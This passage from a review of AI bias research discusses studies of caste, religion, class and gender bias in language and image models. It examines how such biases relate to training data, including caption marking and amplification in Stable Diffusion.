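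The results for caste fit the winner-take-all idea less well. Lower castes did appear in the stories, and a request for another story sometimes pushed General Castes below their real share. The wedding stories also had far more marriages between caste groups than India does. Seth and colleagues compared the rate with what would happen if the model picked each partner's group separately. If p is a group's share of the population, the expected share of mixed marriages is

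mixed marriages = sum over all groups of p × (1 − p)

For example, with invented shares of 30%, 45% and 25%, the formula gives 64.5%, and it would give zero if one group took every role. The stories came fairly close to the formula's predictions, which suggests that the model was assigning caste labels without having learned how rarely people marry across caste lines. But the prompts asked for caste only where relevant, and writers have more reason to mention caste when the couple's families object to the match, so the excess of cross-caste couples could also reflect what people choose to write about.

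### Invented castes and rituals

Some of the castes in the stories do not seem to exist, such as a "Dashkumar" caste in Uttar Pradesh whose customs one story describes. Seth and colleagues searched official lists and then the web for every caste name, and classed those they could not find as hallucinations. They did the same for rituals.

| State | Invented caste names | Stories with invented ritual names |
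|---|---|---|
| Odisha | 18.2% | 96 |
| Tamil Nadu | 4.9% | 32 |
| Rajasthan | 2.8% | 61 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 2.4% | 26 |

One would expect this result from sparse data. A model trained on hundreds of descriptions of a ritual can name it correctly, while one trained on two or three may only produce a name that sounds plausible. The proof by Kalai and colleagues about facts that appear only once in a dataset is consistent with this explanation. If sparse data is the cause, the problem is that the dataset is unreliable, not that it contains prejudice, and more text about Odisha's communities should help.

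But nobody has counted how much text about each state GPT-4 Turbo learned from. Requests for variety also moved the stories about Odisha further from Hinduism than those about any other state, so the model may have made more errors there because it was writing about less familiar groups. A few of the "invented" names may even be real, since Seth and colleagues note that government records document minority castes and religions poorly.

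### Advice about changing religion

Later studies test whether chatbots treat religions evenly when people seek advice. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user told 20 models that they had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The prompts covered switches in both directions between every pair of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which made 182 prompts per model and 3,640 answers in total. GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1, for strong discouragement, to 7, for strong encouragement. On a sample of 28 answers, its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters.

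The researchers looked for asymmetry, such as more support for leaving a religion than for joining it, because a model could reasonably encourage every change of faith or urge caution about all of them. Every model showed some asymmetry. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í Faith, and were least favourable to Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model supported leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses and 103% higher for atheism than for Catholicism.

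The two Muslim groups, Sunni and Shiite, scored close to even. This doesn't show that models have stopped associating Muslims with violence, because the test measured encouragement and gave them little reason to write about violence. Buddhism looked balanced on average, but some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it.

An asymmetry in how a model responds to different changes of faith is not necessarily a bias. Some religions don't seek converts, and a person who leaves a strict group can lose their family, so a careful human adviser might also respond differently. For this reason, Israelsen and colleagues avoid classifying the asymmetries as bias.

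They do argue that post-training plays a crucial part. Differences between models, including differences in how each model treated particular religions, accounted for 36% of the variation in scores, which they consider too much for pretraining data alone to explain. This is plausible, but companies also choose different pretraining data, and the study included no base models. The result shows that web text in general does not determine how a model treats a religion, but it doesn't show which of a company's decisions are responsible.

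### Answers that leave religion out or bring it in

Some of the same researchers also tested whether models leave religion out of their answers. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 150 questions about everyday ethical and personal matters, such as how to forgive someone or save a marriage. None of the questions mentioned religion. Only 8.4% of answers mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, even briefly.

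The researchers also surveyed 1,125 Americans about a larger pool of 343 questions. On average, respondents thought religion would "maybe" come up in an answer. The researchers then built the 150-question test from the questions where these expectations differed most from the models' answers. The 8.4% figure therefore comes from questions selected for a large gap, and the rate for ordinary questions could well be higher. Across all 343 questions, expectations and answers were only weakly correlated (0.257), which is better evidence of a general mismatch.

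The scoring also missed some borderline cases, such as an answer that suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor" but that the paper presents as not mentioning religion. It is also uncertain whether models mention religion more for abstract questions than for practical ones. Wingate and colleagues state this as a main result, but in their breakdown of the 150 questions, grief was among the themes with more religious mentions and the meaning of life was among those with fewer.

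Some common filters keep church pages at an above-average rate, so a shortage of religious text doesn't obviously explain the omission, at least for Christianity. Wingate and colleagues suspect that safety policies and post-training steer models towards secular, therapeutic advice. They found almost no mention of religion in the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic set out how their models should behave. But web pages about grief or marriage may also be mostly secular, and only a test of base models could separate these causes.

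Khan and colleagues found the reverse when a prompt mentioned religion. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write emails from a financial adviser to a client about shares, a house or life insurance. The adviser and the client were each Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, which made 16 pairings. Three researchers ran every prompt on every model, producing 432 emails. Only 12 to 18% had no religious framing, depending on the model and the type of advice.

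That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 15 of the 16 pairings named a religion and so most prompts invited the model to use it. When neither person had a stated religion, none of the emails had religious framing. The more worrying cases paired a religious adviser with a client whose religion was not stated. For these clients, the models brought in the adviser's faith in 21 of 27 combinations of adviser religion, advice type and model, even though nothing suggested that the client shared it. The study measured the wording of the emails, not whether the financial advice changed.

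Khan and colleagues also noticed that the models used Islamic terms such as "halal" and "Sharia" more often and more fluently than Hindu ones. They suggest that the training data contained more text about Islamic finance, but they did not count any training text to check. If they are right, the uneven vocabulary would reflect uneven coverage in the training data rather than hostility.

### Looking for the source in the training text

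No study appears to have counted how often each religion appears in a generative model's training text and then tested whether the model's output follows those counts. Researchers have mostly inferred the cause from the output. For example, GPT-2 continued sentences about God with mainly Christian material. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) suggested that this "could reflect" a larger amount of Christian text in the training data, but gave no count.

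The closest attempt is *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* by Anoop Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2023). They searched text from four pretraining datasets for sentences that contained both a term for Christians, Muslims or Jews and a word associated with anger, fear, joy or sadness. The table gives fear's share of these sentences for each religious group.

| Text | Christian terms | Muslim terms | Jewish terms |
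|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.8% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| BookCorpus (books from the web) | 14.7% | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| Sample of WebText (GPT-2's data) | 16.7% | 36.0% | 28.4% |
| Sample of C4 | 9.3% | 23.1% | 19.7% |

Muslim terms had the highest share of fear in all four, and Christian terms had the highest share of joy. These counts don't distinguish sentences about Muslims who fear an attack on their mosque from sentences that portray Muslims as frightening.

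The team then turned four language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, into classifiers that label the emotion in a sentence, and tested them on sentences that differed only in the religion mentioned. GPT-2's fear scores were clearly higher for the Muslim versions than for the Christian ones, with an average difference of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. BERT, which learned from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, showed a smaller difference of 0.076. This matches the training data, where the gap in fear between Muslim and Christian terms was widest for GPT-2.

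The match fails for Jewish terms, however. They appeared with fear much more often than Christian terms did in GPT-2's data, but GPT-2's fear scores for the two groups did not differ significantly. The extra data used to train the models as classifiers may also have introduced bias, because fear was more common with Muslim terms there too. All four models were trained on that same data, so it can't by itself explain why GPT-2 and BERT differed. Kadan and colleagues tested how models label sentences, and a model that labels a sentence about a Muslim as fearful won't necessarily write frightening stories about Muslims.

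## Tests of model outputs: wealth and social class

Researchers use the term "economic bias" for at least three patterns, and a model can have one without the others. It may treat poor people with hostility or condescension, for example by lecturing about thrift in reply to "What should I tell my neighbour, who is applying for food stamps?" It may portray comfortable lives by default, so that "Describe a family's Saturday morning" nearly always produces a detached house and a piano lesson. Or it may assume that certain groups are poor or rich, and make Jamal a cleaner and Edward a banker when asked only for "a short profile" of each man.

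Reducing one of these biases can make another worse. If a developer added thousands of pictures of poor homes, all from Nigeria, to a dataset, a model trained on it might draw fewer comfortable homes overall but link Nigeria more strongly with poverty.

### Why class is hard to measure

Few texts state a person's class. Readers infer it from jobs, neighbourhoods, schools and names, and these clues can conflict. A retired teacher may have a degree, a small pension and a valuable house. *Classist Tools* (2024) lists income, education and wealth among the components of socioeconomic status. It also describes a British survey that received more than 160,000 responses and led researchers to propose seven classes. *Impoverished Language Technology* (2024) reviewed papers on language technology and found that very few considered class, and those that did had no systematic way of measuring it.

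The studies below use different clues to wealth or class (class labels, job titles, words such as "wealthy" or the look of a house in a picture), so their percentages are not comparable. These clues can also indicate other things. A name can suggest race and religion as well as class, and a dirt road may reflect the country more than the household.

### Judging people by class

In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 language models would judge people by class alone. They wrote 40 question templates with blanks for two people, covering eight themes, including education, language, trustworthiness and crime. In one template, the model has to choose which person an employer should hire for a client-facing job based on first impressions of their clothing, or whom to turn down in the negative version. They filled the blanks with every pairing of working-class, middle-class,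 upper-middle-class and upper-class, which produced 240 prompts, and instructed the model to pick one of the two people in each.

Two researchers read each of the 3,120 answers. They counted an answer as biased if it chose a class, repeated a stereotype or treated class as a sign of competence. They counted it as unbiased if it refused, rejected the premise or criticised the prejudice behind the question.

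| Models | Biased answers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) | 0.42–1.67% |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) | 5.42–7.08% |
| Seven open models | 5.42–20.83% |
| Mistral (Large and Small) | 27.92–33.75% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one biased answer and Mistral Small gave 81. The rate of biased answers also varied widely by theme. Across all models, it was 25.13% for lifestyle, 21.39% for urban and rural backgrounds, 14.36% for etiquette and taste, 2.31% for education and 0.26% for crime.

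An answer counted as biased whether it preferred the working-class or the upper-class candidate, so these rates don't measure hostility to poor people. Kumar and colleagues do not report how often models preferred each. They conclude that bias is strongest between distant classes, but the highest rate they list, 18.92%, was for upper-class against upper-middle-class people, two adjacent and well-off groups. The rate for upper-class against working-class people was 10.58%. Models may be more willing to choose when neither person seems vulnerable.

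Refusals probably explain much of the difference between developers. Anthropic's models refused more than 80% of the prompts and Mistral's fewer than 20%, and Kumar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training. They could not measure the effect of any model's safeguards because they had no version of the model without them. It is also unclear what a model would have chosen if it had not refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave four biased answers, but if it had refused 228 of the 240 prompts (an invented figure), those four would be a third of its remaining answers. Kumar and colleagues add that indirect clues to class, such as a person's job or neighbourhood, drew biased answers without triggering refusals. That would matter more in practice than class labels do, but they give no figures.

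*Born With a Silver Spoon?* (Singh, Keshari and colleagues, 2024) measured sympathy for poor people more directly. It tested seven models on 3,000 dilemmas in which a poor person does something questionable out of need and someone else objects. In one, a mother steals nutritional supplements for her malnourished child, and the model must decide whether she or the pharmacist is in the wrong. GPT-4 sided with the poor person in 157 dilemmas (about 5%), while Yi-6B, the smallest model, did so in 1,883 (about 63%).

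For comparison, four people answered 1,000 of the dilemmas. Two had grown up in wealthy families and earned over $200,000 a year, and two had grown up in poor families and earned under $40,000. The wealthy pair sided with the poor person in 47% of cases and the poor pair in 36%. Four people are too few to represent two social classes, but GPT-4 sided with the poor person much less often than either pair.

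Singh and colleagues interpret GPT-4's answers as showing a lack of empathy. A strict view of the law could produce the same answers, since many of the dilemmas involve theft or trespass. Testing the models on matching dilemmas with rich offenders would help separate the two explanations, but all the offenders in the dataset are poor. The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests, because GPT-4 wrote 1,000 dilemmas and the researchers made the rest by swapping in synonyms. SocioEval covers newer models but doesn't report the direction of their choices, so it can't show whether their answers are any more favorable to poor people.

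### Comfortable lives by default

When language models invent people, they tend to give them good jobs. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families make up characters for simulated group chats. They sorted the characters' jobs into the International Labour Organization's categories and compared the distribution with that of the world's workforce. They also counted how often job titles from each category appear in Google Books, which they used as a stand-in for the models' training text.

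| Category | World workforce, 2023 | Invented characters, by model | Job mentions in Google Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6–62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7–6.4% | 1.7% |

("Elementary" is the organisation's term for jobs such as cleaning and labouring.)

The characters' occupations resemble those in the books far more than those of the world's workforce, as they would if the models had copied frequencies from their training text. But Bian and colleagues did not have the models' training data, so the comparison cannot show that copying caused the resemblance. The share of professionals also varied widely between models, so something besides shared books must affect it. Part of the gap between the characters and the world's workforce reflects geography, because the models learn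 largely from English text and far fewer people farm in rich English-speaking countries.

Professionals include schoolteachers, so this default may be closer to the middle class than to the rich. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models write profiles of people that included their social class. In 1,000 profiles written for a list of male and female names, GPT-4o mini made 74% of people middle-class and none upper-class. The study's effect sizes imply that its real-world reference figure for the upper class was about 16 to 18%. In a smaller test, Command R+ made 82% of people upper-class when the prompt gave no race. Finkley and colleagues cite a study of AI-written bedtime stories whose characters had a limited range of economic backgrounds.

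Evidence about how image models depict "a house" by default is indirect, because researchers have usually named a country in the prompt. Naik (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tested everyday scenes such as parks, food and weddings in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. When the prompt named no place, most scenes most closely resembled the models' images for the United States and Germany, both rich countries.

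Only some more recent image models show wealth by default. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) generated 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things, including houses, cars and stoves, in 16 countries. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the affluence of each picture from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury). The average was 3.82 for FLUX.1 and 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Each model did draw a narrow range of wealth for a given country and object. Basu and colleagues measured the range with

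diversity = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1)

where H is the entropy of the ratings and K is the number of possible ratings, here five. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same rating and 1 if all five ratings are equally common. The models averaged about 0.35, which is equivalent to an even spread over 2.4 of the five levels. But a collection of real photographs from around the world scored only slightly higher, so a narrow range of affluence is weak evidence of a fault in the models.

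### Which groups models make poor or rich

Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, measured how strongly four models linked different groups with poverty. They used nearly a million sentences such as "In the property market, these people are often seen as ___", replaced "these people" with the name of a group, and compared the probabilities of nine words for poor and nine for rich:

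poverty ratio = P(poor words) / [P(poor words) + P(rich words)]

A ratio of 0.5 means the model favours neither. Neutral terms such as "these people" scored about 0.6 in Falcon and Llama 2, the two largest models, so 0.6 is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

| Term | Falcon | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral terms | 0.596 | 0.602 |
| Male terms | 0.527 | 0.528 |
| Female terms | 0.677 | 0.672 |
| Married | 0.349 | 0.376 |
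| Divorced | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.234 | 0.270 |
| Highest-scoring race term | 0.825 (Indigenous) | 0.861 (Latino) |
| Jewish | 0.415 | 0.433 |
| Muslim | 0.720 | 0.742 |

Combining traits could widen the gaps. In Falcon, "widowed indigenous woman" scored 0.867 and "common-law white man" 0.238. GPT-2 showed smaller differences, and BERT almost none. BERT was also worse at choosing words that made sense in the sentence, so its similar scores across groups may be due more to this weakness than to fairness.

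Many of the test sentences describe how a group is "often seen", so a model could complete them with what it has learned is a stereotype. Some of the gaps may also reflect real economic differences, since divorced people often live on one income. The gaps were much smaller when Arzaghi and colleagues used names associated with a group instead of stating race and gender. Falcon's ratio was 0.341 for white men and 0.677 for non-white women when the prompt stated race and gender, but 0.436 and 0.524 when it gave only names.

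Wang and colleagues tested newer models, and their results only partly agree with those for older models. Their prompts either stated a person's group, as in "Hispanic male", or implied it through a name such as Jose. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini portrayed the person as lower-class.

| Group | Stated in the prompt | Implied by a name |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 14% | 29.4% |
| Women | 4% | 23.0% |
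| White | 0% | 44% |
| Black | 14% | 50% |
| Hispanic | 38% | 46% |
| Asian | 0% | 28% |

When prompts stated a person's group, GPT-4o mini made Hispanic and Black people lower-class more often than white people, which is consistent with the older results. But it made women lower-class less often than men, the opposite of the older finding. The gender comparison for names used 500 profiles of each gender, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The other figures come from 50 profiles each and are less certain. The study did not test the older findings on class by marital status or religion.

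GPT-4o mini made people of every racial group poorer when prompts gave names than when they stated races. Post-training may have taught it to answer "middle-class" when a prompt states someone's race, much as it may have taught models to be careful with the word "Muslim". But the gaps between racial groups were also smaller with names, so the names did not simply reveal a prejudice that stating race had hidden. The names seem to have suggested religion too. GPT-4o mini made 80% of the people with white names Jewish and 46% of those with Black names Muslim, but it made all the white and Black people Christian when prompts stated their race.

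The other models had different patterns. When the prompt stated race, Command R+ portrayed 90% of white people as upper-class, while Llama 3.1 portrayed nearly everyone as middle-class. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every prompt about white people and Black men, but portrayed 42% of Black women as upper-class. Wang and colleagues suggest that training data portrays Black people as poor and Asian people as wealthy, but web text alone can't fully explain such large differences between models.

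Image models also connect poverty with race. *A Friendly Face* (2023) found that DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all associated the word "poor" with darker-skinned men. In *GLEaN* (2026), Ding, Bent and Wendell merged many SDXL pictures for each of 40 prompts into a single face by taking the median colour of each pixel. They rated each face's skin tone on a ten-step scale on which higher numbers are darker. "A homeless person" scored 8, "a welfare recipient" 7 and "a trust-funder" 6, but "an elite" also scored 7, so skin tone did not follow wealth exactly. Using the median can also hide a minority, because a merged face would look light if 60% of the pictures showed light skin and 40% showed dark skin.

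In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) compared generated images of people in well-paid roles, such as doctor and chief executive, with images of people in lower-paid ones, such as janitor, farmer and teacher. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 3% of people in the well-paid roles looked Latino and 70% looked white. In the lower-paid roles, 32% looked Latino and 43% looked white. The newer Flux-1 had a smaller gap only because almost everyone it drew looked white, with 96% in the well-paid roles and 88% in the lower-paid ones.

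The study found a similar pattern for places. When prompts described places as "rich", "beautiful" or "peaceful", 99% of Stable Diffusion's pictures looked Western. For words such as "poor", "ugly" and "underdeveloped", 33% looked Western and 37% looked African. Both groups of words mix wealth with beauty, so the figures don't show the effect of poverty alone. Google Images was less lopsided, with 62% of its pictures for the favourable descriptions looking Western.

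In the *GeoDiv* pictures, India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest, with an average affluence of 2.31, while Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. About 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States showed a paved one. Some of this difference is realistic, because average incomes differ greatly between these countries, but the study did not include figures for how affluent a typical house or car looks in each country. Gemini's ratings correlated well with those of local people (0.76), although the team could not recruit raters from Nigeria.

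### Which faults in the data could be responsible

Models' hostility towards poor people could come from prejudiced text. *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025) presents a collection of social media posts labelled for hostility towards people in poverty. But neither Singh and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues examined their models' training data. The wide differences between developers' models in SocioEval suggest that post-training has a large effect on whether a model expresses such judgments.

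A model could learn assumptions about groups from skewed associations in its training data, even if every page is accurate and respectful. If most pictures of Nigerian homes came from charity appeals, a model would have little evidence of Nigeria's middle class. In LAION-400M, poverty was among the topics most closely tied to Black women. Researchers could test this explanation for Falcon by counting how often each group appears with words for rich and poor in the 600 billion tokens of training data that its developers have released. Arzaghi and colleagues did not do this.

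Models' default to comfortable lives could come from training data with little writing by poor people and few pictures of their homes. Filters that favour writing from wealthier areas could add to the shortage, and so could the common practice of keeping only pictures with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of that practice by training versions of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, on 10 billion image-text pairs each. One version learned only from pictures with English captions, and another from pictures with captions in any language, machine-translated into English.

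They tested both versions on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) describes it as 38,479 pictures from homes in 63 countries, with monthly household incomes ranging from about $27 to $19,671. The incomes are estimates based on what each household reported earning and consuming.

The English-only version correctly identified 29.9% of the items from homes with incomes under $200 a month, and 62.4% of those from homes with about $2,000 or more. Training on worldwide data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points, so the English filter was responsible for about a sixth of it. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) also found that training on translated captions improved accuracy on Dollar Street in every income group.

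Developers have little incentive to drop the filter if they judge models by the usual tests. In Pouget and colleagues' experiment, training on worldwide data lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of mostly Western pictures, from 70.4% to 68.2%. General improvements in models may not close the income gap either. *STAMP* (2026) compared many vision models and found that better ones gained more accuracy on photographs from high-income homes than on those from low-income homes.

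All of these models recognise images rather than generate them. A model that fails to recognise a poor family's stove was probably trained on too few pictures of similar stoves, but an image generator trained on the same data might still produce stoves of every kind. To test whether training data also affects generated images in this way, researchers could train one image generator on each of Pouget and colleagues' two datasets and compare how affluent the houses in their images look.

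## Image datasets compared with the models trained on them

Researchers can test whether an image model's gender bias follows its training data by comparing how often women appear in the training images and in the model's output for the same role. For "sailor", for example, they find the training captions that contain the word and calculate what share of the accompanying pictures show women. Then they ask the model for pictures of sailors and calculate the same share.

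A match between the data and the output for one role could be a coincidence, so researchers need to compare many roles. They can then test whether roles with a larger share of women in the data also have a larger share in the output, and whether the output is more imbalanced than the data. The two results can differ because a model could rank roles by their share of women exactly as its data does and still exaggerate every imbalance.

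### Gender across 2,617 social categories

Girrbach and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, using their gender labels for LAION-400M. They started with two published lists of words for people, one with 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and one with 405 words under headings such as appearance and healthcare. They kept the 3,710 words found in WordNet, a standard lexical database, then dropped those that appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M, because a share calculated from so few captions would be unreliable. This left 2,261 categories from the first list and 356 from the second.

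For each category, they collected the captions containing the word and kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men. They measured dataset bias as the share of these pictures that showed women.

CLIP doesn't draw pictures, so its bias needs a different measure. The researchers used cosine similarity, which is higher when CLIP treats a word and a picture as a better match. They compared each category's similarity to pictures of women with its similarity to pictures of men:

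association score = (mean similarity to women − mean similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

Suppose that "sailor" has an average similarity of 0.22 to pictures of women and 0.24 to pictures of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02 (invented figures). Its score is −1, meaning that CLIP places "sailor" one standard deviation closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women. The score doesn't translate naturally into a percentage, so it can show whether CLIP ranks the categories in the same order as the data, but not whether CLIP exaggerates the differences.

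The CLIP models came from OpenCLIP, an open project that has trained its own versions on LAION-400M. The researchers fitted a straight line relating the association score to dataset bias. The line accounted for 71% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.71) when the pictures of women and men came from LAION-400M itself, and 57% and 64% when they came from two other collections. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. It was weaker for the second list of words, probably because that list includes general adjectives that often describe things other than people.

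For image generation, Girrbach and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. They used prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" for all 3,710 words and collected 100 pictures per word from each model, or 742,000 in total. They kept only pictures that showed exactly one person with a clear perceived gender, and generated up to 500 pictures for a word until they found enough. Women's share of these pictures followed their share in the dataset about as closely as CLIP's scores had, with an R² of 0.64 for one model and 0.63 for the other.

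### What "60–70% of gender bias" means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that counts in the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure is an R², which measures how well the differences between roles in the data predict the differences between roles in the model. It does not mean that the data causes 60–70% of the skew, or that balancing the data would remove that much.

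An invented example shows how these readings differ. Suppose women make up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training pictures for four roles, and 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the pictures the model generates. All four points lie on a straight line, so R² is 1 and the data "predicts 100%" of the bias. Yet in every role, women's share is 20 percentage points lower in the model's pictures than in the training pictures, and the counts don't explain why.

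Predictions for a single role can also be far off. If women's share varied between roles with a standard deviation of 30 points, an R² of 0.64 would still leave a typical error of 18 points. Some of that error would be sampling noise in the training data, since a role with only 50 usable training pictures has a sampling error of about 7 points. The true relationship may therefore be stronger than the reported one.

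The correlation could also come from something other than the training data. Most web collections probably contain more male sailors than female ones, so counts from a different dataset might predict the models' output nearly as well. This matters most for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two datasets to be similar. If they differ, the mismatch probably weakened the correlation. But Stable Diffusion also depends on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data nobody outside the company can count. The OpenCLIP result is easier to attribute to the training data, because those models were trained on the same dataset the researchers labelled.

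Girrbach and colleagues think the relationship between gender balance in the data and in Stable Diffusion's output is S-shaped rather than linear, with the model pushing moderate imbalances towards all-male or all-female output. A curved fit raised R² by only one to three points, however, partly because many categories with mostly women in the data still produced mostly men. CLIP also tended to lean male on categories that appeared about equally with both genders. Direct counts don't explain this extra lean towards men.

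### Crime words and race

The relationship was much weaker within narrow groups of words. Girrbach and colleagues repeated the CLIP test with 59 crime words and 42 personality traits. Every crime word except "felony" leaned male in both the data and the model, but how far a word leaned in the data poorly predicted how far it leaned in CLIP. The words were few and nearly all leaned the same way, which left little variation to predict. The strong overall result may therefore depend on large contrasts between very male and very female roles.

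The comparison for race was inconclusive, and the researchers suggest testing models trained on rebalanced data instead. They did not make the comparison for religion or economic status.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of a dataset on racial bias can depend on the model. Girrbach and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Birhane's team tested 14 CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M or the larger LAION-2B. For some large models, training on the larger dataset raised the probability of labelling Black men "criminal" by 65% and Latino men by 69%. For some smaller models, it lowered the probability, so counting crime words in the captions would not have been enough to predict both results.

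### Comparing models trained on different datasets

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested the link differently in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets to see whether bias varied with the dataset. Their association score was much like the one above, but measured whether a model linked groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. They ran 26 tests on each model, covering race, gender, age and comparisons such as flowers with insects.

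They then used a regression to separate the effects of the dataset, the network's design, the number of parameters and the amount of data. Only the choice of dataset had a clear effect. Models trained on LAION data scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those trained on CC12M, a smaller dataset whose builders had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality scored 0.61 higher.

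This result is better evidence that data matters than a correlation within one dataset, because the data itself varied. But the datasets differed in many ways at once, so the result can't show that removing names helped. A higher score also isn't always worse, because the regression pooled social groups with flowers and insects, and a model that associates flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects may simply be better at interpreting images. For gender, a positive score meant that a model associated women with pleasant things more than it did men. The score didn't measure whether the model draws women as surgeons.

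### The amplification paradox

In 2023, Seshadri and colleagues asked whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the imbalances in its training data. Their study covers older models, but it changed how researchers measure amplification. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts. For comparison, they sampled 500 LAION captions naming each occupation. They kept only pictures with a single face and a gender label assigned with high confidence. In a sample of 200 pictures, 98% of the labels matched the majority view of seven people.

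They defined amplification as the change in distance from an even split:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 20.6% of the training pictures for engineers but only 2.6% of the pictures generated from the prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer". The distance from an even split grew from 29.4 to 47.4 points, an amplification of 18 points. The average amplification across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

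The result seemed paradoxical because training penalises a model for exaggerating its data. Seshadri and colleagues explained most of it by looking at how people write captions.

### How marking makes a faithful model look biased

Linguists call a category unmarked if it is the default and doesn't need to be stated, and marked if speakers name it explicitly. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) traces how researchers extended this idea from grammar to social groups. For example, a caption writer may put "mechanic" under a picture of a man but "female mechanic" under a picture of a woman.

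In LAION, 59.5% of the captions in Seshadri and colleagues' sample gave a gender through a word, a pronoun or a name. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women did so, compared with 30% of those for men. Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 pictures of mechanics, of whom 250 are women, and apply those rates:

| | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 250 | 750 | 25% |
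| Captions that state gender | 170 | 225 | 43% |
| Captions that don't | 80 | 525 | 13% |

A user who types "a photo of a mechanic" hasn't stated a gender, so the comparable captions are those in the last row, which don't state one either. A model that exactly matched the gender ratio for those captions would show women in 13% of its images. A researcher who compared this with the 25% in the whole dataset would report amplification of about 12 percentage points, even though the model had added no bias.

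The reverse can happen for jobs held mostly by women, if caption writers specify "male nurse". Across the 62 occupations, captions were less likely to state that someone was a woman when women were more common in the training pictures (correlation −0.458).

Under this explanation, the user still gets 13% women from a dataset with 25%, but the cause is the captions rather than the training process. A developer could therefore address it by rewriting the captions, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

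### Making the captions and prompts comparable

Removing captions that stated a gender cut the average amplification from 12.57 points to 8.66. Other differences remained, because training captions are more varied than test prompts. Captions containing "president" included the heads of companies and local associations, while the generated pictures mostly showed what looked like national leaders. For "teacher", the training data included guitar and percussion teachers, but the generated pictures showed classrooms.

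The researchers therefore used a language model to find the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. The average similarity between captions and prompts rose from 0.385 to 0.704. Combining this with the removal of gendered captions reduced the amplification further:

| Training captions compared with the prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
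| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4 came from differences between the prompts and the training captions. Using the training captions as prompts removed almost all of the apparent amplification, partly because when a caption stated a gender, the model drew that gender 98% of the time.

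Selecting similar captions could itself hide some amplification. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the language model used to choose the captions is itself biased. If it placed captions about stereotypical engineers closer to the word "engineer", the selected training pictures would look more skewed and the image generator's output less exaggerated. Their method also misses any picture of an engineer whose caption doesn't contain the word. Friedrich and colleagues selected LAION pictures by their visual similarity to the prompt and did report amplification, but the model used to measure similarity could have been biased in the same way.

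### What the averages leave out

The amplification formula works only if the same gender is in the majority in the data and the output. Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations where the majority changed, and for five occupations it changed with every prompt. The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are as follows:

| Occupation | Women in training pictures | Women in generated pictures, by prompt |
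|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 65.2% | 4.8–18.3% |
| Dentist | 58.6% | 4.4–41.8% |
| Painter | 52.6% | 3.6–36.4% |
| Assistant | 44.6% | 56.3–75.6% |
| Author | 42.8% | 53.0–83.6% |

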